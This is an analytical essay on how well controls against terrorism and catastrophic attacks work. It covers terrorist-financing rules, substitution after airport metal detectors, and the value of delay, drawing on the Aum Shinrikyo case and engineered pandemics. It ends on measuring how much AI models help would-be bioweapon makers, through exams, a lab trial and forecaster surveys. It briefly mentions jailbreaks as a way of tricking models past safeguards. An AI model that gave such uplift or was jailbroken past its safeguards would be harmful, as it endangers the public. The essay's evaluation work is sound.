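In 2017 the terrorism scholar Peter Neumann argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that the war on terrorist financing had failed, and he saw no evidence that it had ever defeated a terrorist campaign. The main example was Islamic State (ISIS), the militant group that then ruled parts of Iraq and Syria. According to Ferencsik, ISIS's budget was estimated at $1.9 billion in 2014, while the terrorist assets that governments had frozen worldwide came to $60 million in 2017.

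ISIS got most of its money from territory it controlled, through taxes, oil, ransoms and the contents of local banks. KAS (2016), a report from a German political foundation, estimates that ISIS took $400 million in cash in Mosul alone. Foreign banks could do little to stop this income. Neumann added that they could not spot very cheap attacks either, and that the controls placed a heavy burden on banks and charities.

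Matthew Levitt and Katherine Bauer, both former US Treasury officials, replied that nobody expected to bankrupt terrorism. They argued that the controls force groups to move money in slower and riskier ways, and that financial records help investigators find people. In 2003, for example, a suspect's transactions led the United States to the man it believed had planned the Bali bombings. Levitt and Bauer also credited financial intelligence with helping stop a 2006 plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain and a 2007 plot in Germany. They cited al-Qaeda's finance chief, who complained in a propaganda video that the group was short of money.

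Neumann replied that these were anecdotes and that none of the critics had offered systematic data. The anecdotes support the claim that financial records sometimes help catch plotters, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the police would have caught the same people anyway. The airliner case is also less clear than Levitt and Bauer suggested. They described large transfers from a British charity to the suspected bombers, but Oftedal reports that an official inquiry into a charity where one plotter worked could neither prove nor disprove that it had funded terrorism. The finance chief's complaint may be true, but he was asking for donations and so had a reason to exaggerate.

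Neumann's comparison shows that asset freezes could not bankrupt a group with its own territory and oil, but it doesn't show that the controls have failed. The amount frozen leaves out donations that people never made for fear of punishment, and money that authorities left alone so they could watch it. It can also include money that never belonged to terrorists. After September 2001 the US government froze the assets of al-Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer company. Investigators failed to establish its alleged links to al-Qaeda, according to Roth and colleagues, and most of the money frozen in the United States went back to its owners.

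Neumann was also writing about whole campaigns, while Levitt and Bauer's best examples were individual plots. Financial intelligence could stop several plots without ending any group's campaign. For ordinary terrorism that might be a disappointing return on billions of dollars, but stopping a single plot that would have killed thousands of people could justify the cost.

A review of foiled plots could measure this value better than the amount of money frozen does. Reviewers would check whether financial records gave the police a lead in each plot that they would not otherwise have had in time. The review would still count only successes and leave out the plots that nobody found. Zerden (2022), in *What We Have and Haven't Learned About Terrorism Financing*, notes that there has been little empirical research on what the controls achieve.

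### A natural experiment in Pakistan

The best evidence that money affects the number of attacks comes from Limodio's study of religious donations in Pakistan. Muslims give part of their wealth to charity each year, a duty called zakat, which Pakistanis usually fulfil around Ramadan. The government collects some zakat through a 2.5 per cent levy on bank deposits, but only from Sunni Muslims whose deposits exceed a threshold.

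That threshold is the value of about 612 grams of silver, and the government announces it two days before collecting the levy. When silver is expensive, the threshold is higher, so fewer people pay the levy and more give to charities instead. Most charities do legitimate work, but some have had ties to terrorist groups. The world price of silver therefore changes how much money these groups receive, for reasons unrelated to local policing or support for terrorism.

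Limodio followed 1,750 cities from 1970 to 2018, comparing mainly Sunni cities with others, the Ramadan period with the rest of the year, and years of expensive silver with years of cheap silver. A rise in the silver price from its average of $9 an ounce to about $16, one standard deviation, increased donations by 6 to 8 per cent in Sunni areas. It also made attacks more likely:

| Type of attack | Average chance per city per month | Increase with expensive silver, in percentage points |
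|---|---|---|
| Any attack | 0.75% | 0.48 |
| Bombing or armed assault | 0.64% | 0.38 |
| Other types, such as kidnapping | 0.17% | 0.07 |

The overall increase equals almost two-thirds of the average monthly risk. It lasted only for the month in which Ramadan began and the month after, so it would add about a tenth to an average city's risk over a year. Limodio also reports a 2 per cent rise in the number of attacks, but that figure depends heavily on the choice to add 0.01 to each count before taking the logarithm, so the change in monthly risk is a better guide.

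The timing suggests that terrorist groups have trouble saving money or moving it between cities. Otherwise they could spend it when and where it was most useful, and attacks would not cluster around the donations. Local members may be short of cash even when the organisation is rich. Limiting their money could then prevent fairly cheap attacks in Pakistan, even though a European cell might pay for the same attack out of wages.

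Limodio concludes that the extra money paid for bombings and armed assaults, while the number of cheaper attacks hardly changed. Explosives were the only weapons whose use increased. But cheaper attacks were rarer to begin with, and their estimated increase was about 40 per cent of their average, compared with 60 per cent for bombings and armed assaults. The estimate for cheaper attacks is uncertain enough that they may not have increased at all, so the difference between the two types is less clear than Limodio suggests.

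Several checks make it more likely that the donations caused the increase. Sunni groups accounted for most of it, even when Limodio compared different groups in the same city and month. Attacks did not rise around Eid al-Adha, another festival when people give to charity, but one when the price of silver does not affect donations. The increase was also no larger near mines, where expensive silver might have led people to fight over it.

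The increase was several times larger where more charities dealt mainly in cash, which is harder to trace. But areas with more charities overall had a smaller increase, perhaps because the charities provided public services, so shutting charities down indiscriminately could do harm. Limodio also used posts on extremist internet forums to measure recruitment. Extra donations did not increase recruitment, but they led to more attacks when recruitment was already high.

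The study is stronger evidence that extra money causes attacks than that taking money away prevents them. The whole effect came from the years when silver was most expensive, and attacks did not fall when it was cheap. Limodio also stresses that the results are specific to Pakistan.

Nobody knows how much of the money reached terrorist groups, so the effect of each extra dollar is hard to estimate. In an earlier draft, *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment and Attacks*, Limodio (2018) put the elasticity of attacks to financing at 0.08, so doubling the money would produce about 6 per cent more attacks. In ProMarket, Limodio instead put the increase at 25 per cent. If cuts worked the same way in reverse, halving a group's money would prevent between 5 and 20 per cent of its attacks.

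### Why compliance may have no visible effect

Ferencsik tested whether the controls themselves had an effect by comparing 138 countries that had suffered at least one terrorist attack between late 2004 and 2016. Each country's score was the number of FATF's nine terrorist-financing recommendations it largely or fully followed. The median was two, and fifty countries scored zero. Ferencsik found no statistically significant link between compliance and either the number of attacks or the share that used expensive weapons.

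The result for the number of attacks is less clear than that summary suggests. Across all 138 countries, compliance with each additional recommendation was associated with about 20 per cent fewer attacks, a statistically significant result. When Ferencsik excluded Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan because they contained active war zones, the estimate fell to about 10 per cent and was no longer significant. By a rough calculation, the remaining data are consistent with anything from 19 per cent fewer attacks per recommendation to 1 per cent more. That range is too wide to show whether compliance reduces attacks.

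Even a strong link would not have proved that the rules prevent attacks, since well-run countries may find it easier both to follow the rules and to prevent violence. Ferencsik partly addressed this by looking at changes within 33 countries that FATF or its partners had rated twice, and again found no significant link. The study also measured cost crudely. It counted any attack with a gun or a bomb as expensive, so the Madrid bombings would have counted as expensive even though they cost $10,000.

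Limodio's and Ferencsik's findings can both be true, because Limodio studied whether money leads to attacks, while Ferencsik studied whether following the rules against terrorist financing leads to fewer attacks. Rules that don't reduce terrorists' money can fail to prevent attacks, even if less money would mean fewer attacks. Ferencsik's main result also leaves out Pakistan, the only country Limodio studied.

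The rules might also reduce attacks by too little to detect. If full compliance cut terrorist groups' money by a tenth, attacks would fall by about 3 per cent on the larger of Limodio's two estimates. The countries in Ferencsik's data had between 1 and 21,863 attacks each, so a difference that small would be impossible to see.

### The position since 2025

Enforcement remains weak in most countries. FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) reports that 69 per cent of the jurisdictions assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing. It also describes how terrorists remained able to use the international financial system over the previous decade.

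The 69 per cent figure measures how well police and courts do their work, not what share of terrorist money gets through. It means studies of the present system can't show what strong enforcement everywhere would achieve. Better enforcement might stop more plots, or it might mainly produce more convictions of people who send small sums to groups abroad.

Terrorists' finances have also become harder to monitor. According to *New FATF Insights on Terrorist Financing*, a summary of the FATF update by the Cayman Islands' financial regulator, CIMA, groups rely more on regional hubs and self-financed cells, and combine couriers and shell companies with crowdfunding and cryptocurrencies. Bauer and Levitt's *Funding in Place* (2022) describes a similar move towards raising money locally. Stronger checks on international transfers could still hinder an organisation that needs to pay for a large weapons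 programme abroad, but they would do little to stop someone who can pay for an attack out of wages.

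## How to allow for substitution and delay

The formula for annual risk leaves out how blocked actors respond. They may take another route, so judging a control by its interception rate usually overstates its value. Terrorist groups that could no longer use banks safely turned to couriers, and methamphetamine users whose local laboratories closed probably switched to Mexican imports. A control that only delays plotters can still reduce the risk if someone uses the time to catch them or build a better defence.

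### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

The best-known study of substitution concerns airport metal detectors. US airports installed them from 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide until then.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that after airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. It used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by type. In its model, the number of attacks of each type in a quarter depends on the recent numbers of all types, plus a term that applies only once the detectors are in use. The size of this term estimates how much each type of attack then rose or fell.

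The size of the shift is uncertain. In the 1993 results that Sandler quotes, the detectors led to 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. In *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) report later estimates of about 12 fewer hijackings and only four or five more hostage incidents of other kinds. But they also report that attacks with casualties rose by about 9 a quarter at first and 12 in the long run. Few hijackings before 2001 killed anyone, so terrorists who gave them up often turned to something deadlier.

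Other research finds a similar pattern, though most of it covers the same years. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. Five of the seven dealt with airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, their combined result was about 6 fewer hijackings and 7 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no statistically significant change in the total.

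Some of the extra kidnappings that look like substitution might have happened without the detectors. Airports almost everywhere installed them at once, so researchers have no similar group of airports without them for comparison. Terrorism was also growing. International attacks averaged 290 a year from 1968 to 1972 and 399 a year over the next five years, according to US State Department figures that Sandler reproduces.

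*Testing a rational choice model* (Dugan 2005) found that metal detectors and checkpoints reduced new hijacking attempts, but that policies against hijacking affected only people with motives other than terrorism. If that is right, the detectors can't explain much of the rise in terrorist kidnappings.

Substitution doesn't always happen. Enders and Sandler found that incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings. But when the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on its diplomatic sites fell from about eight a quarter to three, while assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the walls increased.

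### When a move to another route is still a gain

The rise in deadly attacks after 1973 is a much weaker argument against controls that block only one route when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the alternatives can't cause one. Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a pathogen that would kill a million people, an average of 10,000 deaths per attempt. If a control makes the group bomb trains instead, killing 50 people in each of four attacks, the control has led to 200 deaths but prevented an average of 10,000. Sandler likewise counts a shift to a target where fewer people would die as a return on security spending.

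The casualty figures may understate what the metal detectors achieved. Hijackings in the early 1970s killed few people, but a hijacked airliner could kill thousands. In 1986 hijackers in Karachi meant to crash a plane into an Israeli city, and in 1994 others meant to crash one into Paris, but commandos stopped both. Because metal detectors prevented many hijackings, they might have been worth having for the few that could have ended in such a crash, even though ordinary terrorism became deadlier.

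In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses that switch methods when one becomes more expensive. A group that chose its best method first will do worse with its second choice. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose anthrax attack failed, may be an example. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, apparently because it feared that the police could trace a purchase. It looked elsewhere, and the most likely explanation for its failure is that it never obtained a dangerous strain.

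But groups sometimes pursue weapons they could never build, and a control that drives them away from those may push them towards ones that work. After its biological weapons failed, Aum relied on chemical ones, which killed about 20 people in two attacks.

### Putting substitution into the formula

The base example had two attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and a control that stopped 60 per cent of them. That leaves 0.8 attempts on the original route and 1.2 blocked ones. Suppose half the blocked attempts move to another route, where the chance of success is 0.5 per cent:

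Annual risk = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.011

The control has cut the annual risk from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent, so it removes 45 per cent of the risk instead of 60 per cent. The ten-year risk is 10.4 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent if nobody moved and 18.1 per cent with no control. More generally:

Share of risk removed = interception rate × (1 − share who move × chance on new route ÷ chance on old route)

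If every actor moves to a new route that is just as likely to succeed, the control achieves nothing. If they all move to a route with a 2 per cent chance of success, the annual risk rises from 2 to 3.2 per cent. That could happen if they had overlooked the better route or wrongly thought it was harder.

The share who move should include people the control deters as well as those it stops. Most would-be hijackers after 1973 probably never tested the detectors. If success on the new route would do less damage, the last part of the formula should also be multiplied by the damage there divided by the damage on the old route. If the new route can't cause a catastrophe, that part is zero, and the control in the example removes the full 60 per cent of the catastrophic risk.

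How well the substitute works compared with the blocked route matters more than whether anyone switches. For example, a person who loses access to a leading AI model may turn to a weaker or open-weight one, but the block still helps if that model is much less useful.

A second control on the new route recovers some of the lost value. If it also stops 60 per cent of the attempts that arrive there, and the actors it stops then give up, the annual risk falls to 0.92 per cent and the two controls together remove 54 per cent of the risk. Sandler prefers policies that reduce terrorists' resources, because a group needs people and money for every kind of attack. Similarly, a control on something that all the dangerous routes require leaves less room for substitution.

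Substitution between countries can make a control look better than it is. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that tighter borders after September 2001 moved attacks from North America and Europe to the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Even before then, international terrorists attacked American interests 111 times in 1998 and 200 times in 2000, with no attacks on US soil in either year. A government that counts only attacks at home would credit its controls with preventing attacks that had moved to other countries. With a pathogen that spreads between people, moving the release abroad would do little to protect the government's own citizens.

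### Delay to a single plot

Delaying a plot gives the police longer to find it and the group longer to run out of money, quarrel or lose interest. How much that helps depends on how likely these things are during the extra time. Suppose a plot takes five years and a control adds two more. If the police have a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, the chance that they find it in time rises from 67 to 79 per cent. If they have only a 2 per cent chance each year, it rises from 10 to 13 per cent.

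The authorities had years to catch Aum Shinrikyo. The fullest account of the cult's weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early research, uses the study to set out the sequence of events.

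The cult began its biological programme in 1990, after a humiliating election defeat, and made its first attacks that year. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. That autumn the police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant there. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It restarted the biological work in 1992 and failed again in 1993.

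Despite its money and trained scientists, Aum struggled at nearly every stage. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), senior members also exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. In June 1994 the cult killed seven people in Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin, and in March 1995 it killed twelve on the Tokyo subway.

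The police could have acted much earlier. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) records that families were complaining of kidnappings and assaults by 1989. That November, cult members murdered a lawyer who represented the cult's opponents, along with his wife and baby son. In 1993 neighbours complained about a smell from a cult building in Tokyo. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In July 1994, two weeks after Matsumoto, officers went to the cult's main compound because of another strange smell. The cult refused to let them in, and they did not pursue the matter.

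CNAS describes the police pursuit of the cult as "remarkably lax" but found that even occasional police action led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. The 1990 arrests delayed the cult by more than a year, although they had nothing to do with weapons. After the July 1994 visit, the cult apparently destroyed equipment it had used at Matsumoto, which may have left it with a worse method for the subway attack.

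The delay was largely wasted because nobody used it to investigate, and it gave the cult time to change weapons. The outcome was also partly luck. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands could have died on the subway if the cult had made fewer mistakes.

Pressure on a group can also bring an attack forward. The Senate staff learned that Aum's leaders had planned the subway attack to disrupt the police investigation after discovering that they were about to be raided. A hurried attack may be less likely to succeed, but investigators who close in slowly and let the group find out risk provoking one.

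### Delay before a capability spreads

Another kind of delay affects everyone who might one day be able to carry out an attack. The biologist Kevin Esvelt argues for this kind of delay for engineered pandemics. He told the US House of Representatives that, as far as anyone knew, nobody yet had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people were likely to gain it soon (Esvelt 2021). An attacker would have to know of a virus that would cause a pandemic and obtain an infectious sample. Esvelt therefore wants scientists to avoid identifying such viruses, and estimates that successfully identifying one would multiply the number of people with access at least a hundredfold.

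In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) expects that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will have access to the information they would need to cause a pandemic alone. Esvelt proposes delaying that point to allow time to build systems that reliably detect new threats and prevent nearly all infections. Once those systems exist, access to the information would matter much less.

Suppose the annual risk is 2 per cent and a lasting defence will arrive in year ten. Without a delay, the total risk until then is 18.1 per cent. If a control keeps the capability from spreading for the first two years, the world is exposed for eight years instead of ten, and the total risk falls to 1 − exp(−0.02 × 8), or 14.8 per cent. A control that stopped 20 per cent of attempts throughout the ten years would reduce the total risk by the same amount.

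The sooner the defence arrives, the more a fixed delay is worth:

| Year in which the defence arrives | Total risk, no delay | Total risk, two-year delay | Cut in the average number of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 5.8% | 40% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 14.8% | 20% |
| 20 | 33.0% | 30.2% | 10% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 61.7% | 4% |

These figures assume that the risk is constant, but if Esvelt is right it will grow as more people gain access. If it starts at zero and climbs by 0.4 percentage points a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is again 18.1 per cent. Delaying the whole climb by two years lowers that chance to 12.0 per cent, because it removes the two most dangerous years. The average number of catastrophes falls by 36 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when the risk is constant.

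Esvelt forecasts how many people could cause a pandemic, but the number who would try is much more uncertain. If 30,000 people had the ability and one in a million of them tried each year, there would be an attempt about every 33 years. If one in 10,000 tried each year, there would be three attempts a year. Delay is useful in both cases but far more urgent in the second.

A control that slows attackers may also slow the defence. Researchers look for dangerous viruses in advance to prepare for natural pandemics, so avoiding that research might delay some vaccines. If the two-year delay in the example also pushed the defence back by one year, the total risk would be 16.5 per cent. If it pushed the defence back by two years, the total would return to 18.1 per cent, and the control would only postpone the danger.

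### If no defence ever comes

Without a lasting defence, a two-year delay only moves the first catastrophe back by two years on average. Someone could reasonably conclude that the control isn't worthwhile.

Delaying a catastrophe has some value even if it still happens, because the victims live longer, but the value is fairly small. If they would have lived another 40 years on average without the catastrophe, a two-year delay gives them a twentieth of the extra years that prevention would.

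Delay is worth more if catastrophes can recur. If the risk of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, a delay that removes the risk for two years prevents 0.04 catastrophes on average. That gain isn't cancelled later unless the plotters who had to wait all act at once when the delay ends. If the first catastrophe would end civilisation, no others can follow it, so the only gain is the extra two years.

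A better reply is that nobody can rule out a future defence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone completes one, and a 2 per cent annual risk of catastrophe. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or 16.7 per cent. A two-year delay gives the defenders a head start and lowers that chance to 13.6 per cent. But if the chance of completing a defence is only 1 per cent a year, the same delay lowers it only from 66.7 to 65.3 per cent. The case for delay therefore depends mostly on whether anyone is making progress on a defence.

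### Signs that a control only moves or postpones the risk

For common attacks, the clearest sign of substitution is that the type of attack a control targets becomes rarer while the total number of attacks stays the same. To detect this, investigators need counts of the likely alternatives from before the control began, including those in other countries. Catastrophic attacks are too rare to count, so investigators have to look at earlier stages. They may learn from captured plans and informants what a group intended to do next. If people turned away by one supplier keep going to another, the first supplier's control is moving some of the risk to the second.

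A fall that soon reverses suggests delay, as when methamphetamine use recovered within eighteen months of the 1995 clampdown. A fall can also be offset by an earlier rise. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, terrorists brought forward attacks they had planned for later. Attacks on American and British targets rose sharply, then dropped steeply while the groups rebuilt their resources. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that the average number of attacks did not change, so counting only the quiet months would have made the raid look effective.

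When a control is meant to delay a threat, someone should be able to say what the extra time is for, who is doing the work and when they expect to finish. With a single plot, investigators should use the time to follow up each warning, which the Japanese police did not do. With a spreading capability, the work should bring a defence closer to completion each year. If the defence is ten years away when a two-year delay begins and still ten years away when it ends, the control has only postponed the danger.

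## How to measure the help an AI model gives an attacker

A safeguard on an AI model can remove only the risk that the model adds. Someone who could have built a weapon from textbooks can still do so after the model refuses to help. The value of the safeguard therefore depends on the model's uplift, meaning how much it helps an attacker beyond what other sources already provide.

In the base example, two attempts a year with a 1 per cent chance of success made an annual risk of 2 per cent. If a model raises that chance to 1.4 per cent, the annual risk becomes 2.8 per cent. A perfect safeguard would bring it back to 2 per cent, removing 29 per cent of the total. If the model raises the chance to 5 per cent, the annual risk is 10 per cent and a perfect safeguard removes 80 per cent of it. In general:

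Largest share of risk a safeguard can remove = 1 − 1 ÷ uplift

Here uplift is the chance of success with the model divided by the chance without it. The formula assumes that every attacker uses the model and that the number of attempts stays the same. If the model also leads more people to try, it adds more risk than the formula shows, and a safeguard could remove more risk too.

### What a wrong result costs

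If a test for dangerous abilities gives a false negative, the developer releases a model with too little protection even though it gives attackers serious help. If the test gives a false positive, the developer restricts a model that would have added little risk.

False positives waste engineering time and block honest scientists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 because they stopped too much legitimate work. It kept the blocks on riskier subjects such as virology.

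A false negative can cost far more, so a developer shouldn't wait until serious help is likely. Let p be the probability that the model gives serious help, B the net benefit of safeguards if it does, and C their cost if it doesn't. Safeguards are worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is twenty times C, safeguards are worthwhile whenever p is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. They would therefore be worth adding if testing left a 10 per cent chance that the model gives an attacker serious help, even though the model is probably harmless.

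### Knowledge tests

The easiest evidence to collect is the model's score on an exam. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cover problems that come up in virology experiments, and some include images. Experts averaged 22 per cent. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Such exams were most useful while models failed them, because a model that knew less than a virologist was unlikely to make a novice as capable as one. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could use that knowledge to carry out an experiment.

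Harder tests can still distinguish between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many exam tasks are no longer informative, but recent models have improved on difficult tasks that may matter more for real attacks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can complete biology tasks that also require software skills, and the leading models match or beat experts. In one check outside the exam, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to join pieces of DNA successfully.

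Researchers can also give the exam to people, with and without a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review. But *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, notes that accuracy rose from 5 per cent to only 17 per cent. The tasks also required no laboratory work.

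### The Active Site trial

The largest test in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

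Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without a teacher or written instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

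The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. At first these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

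| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed all three core tasks. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, though the AI group got further through most of the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

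With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95 per cent range from 0.7 to 2.35 times. If AI had the same effect on real attacks, a perfect safeguard on those models could have removed about 24 per cent of the risk at the central estimate and 57 per cent at the top of the range.

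The trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Suppose someone initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. If the trial had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly detecting an effect, a negative result should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50 to 40 per cent. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

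The trial may also have underestimated or overestimated how much AI would help a real attacker. Participants could not study at home, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might use the models better and work for longer than eight weeks. But Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate, simplified tasks, whereas an attacker would have to find the materials and complete the whole process.

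### What has changed since 2025

Some of the failures in the trial came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, working with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them finished, so a lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

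The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. If all 60 who ordered materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got good advice may also have been better at the laboratory work. Still, it suggests that a trial with 2026 models could find a larger effect.

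In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is weak protection because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. But few novices, with or without AI, managed the later steps.

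Laboratory robots could make practical skill less important. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory procedure OpenAI's newest model could carry out by itself in simulation. A trial in which novices do everything by hand would miss this kind of help.

Developers' own tests in 2026 mostly involved written plans. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, biology experts rated the model's uplift at a median of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. The model also made mistakes, such as errors of scale and guessed doses. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these mistakes than those who didn't, so a trial with novices may be a poor guide to how much the same model would help a trained biologist.

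The time savings have grown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November tests of Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a model can save a lot of time on plans that still wouldn't work.

A trial's result also depends on what it compares the model with. In a small trial with novices, the AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the novices with Beam produced lower-scoring plans than those with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is the right comparison for deciding whether releasing Beam adds risk, since attackers could already use Kimi K3. But the trial doesn't show how much either model helps compared with the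 internet alone. If every developer compared its model only with the latest rival, each release could look harmless while the total risk kept growing.

### What forecasters expect

Even a perfect trial wouldn't show how many people would use their new skills to attack, so researchers also ask experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave these answers:

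| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI raises the risk from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent, an increase of 0.95 percentage points. The measures lower it to 0.4 per cent, a reduction of 0.85 points. That is about 89 per cent of the added risk, but 68 per cent of the total risk, because most of the original 0.3 per cent remains.

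These figures are the experts' judgements, and nobody has observed the measures preventing an epidemic. The experts also assumed unusually strong measures. The most advanced models would have to stay closed and have safeguards against jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into answering). Major economies would also make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. Safeguards on closed models alone would probably achieve less, since attackers could use open-weight models instead.

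The experts were also wrong about how soon AI would reach the level in the second row. Most expected it after 2030, but o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers mean the yearly risk should have risen to about 1.5 per cent.

A later survey found no such rise. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people about the Active Site trial and about the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. The respondents' median estimate of that risk was again 0.3 per cent, although o3 had already reached the level that the earlier respondents had said would raise it. The two surveys asked different people and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so their results aren't strictly comparable. But people may overestimate how much a hypothetical event would change their minds.

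The forecasters expected AI to help far more than it did in the trial. Their median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30 and 40 per cent, and the superforecasters were the closest, with 8 and 16 per cent.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having learned the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small change makes sense, because the trial was small and tested only novices using models from 2025.

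Parry and colleagues also asked what results from a future trial would worry the forecasters. If 25 per cent of an AI group succeeded and 5 per cent of an internet group did, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in novices' success would therefore only about double the estimated risk. This is plausible, because the estimate also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which don't depend on what novices can do.

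The median does not show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

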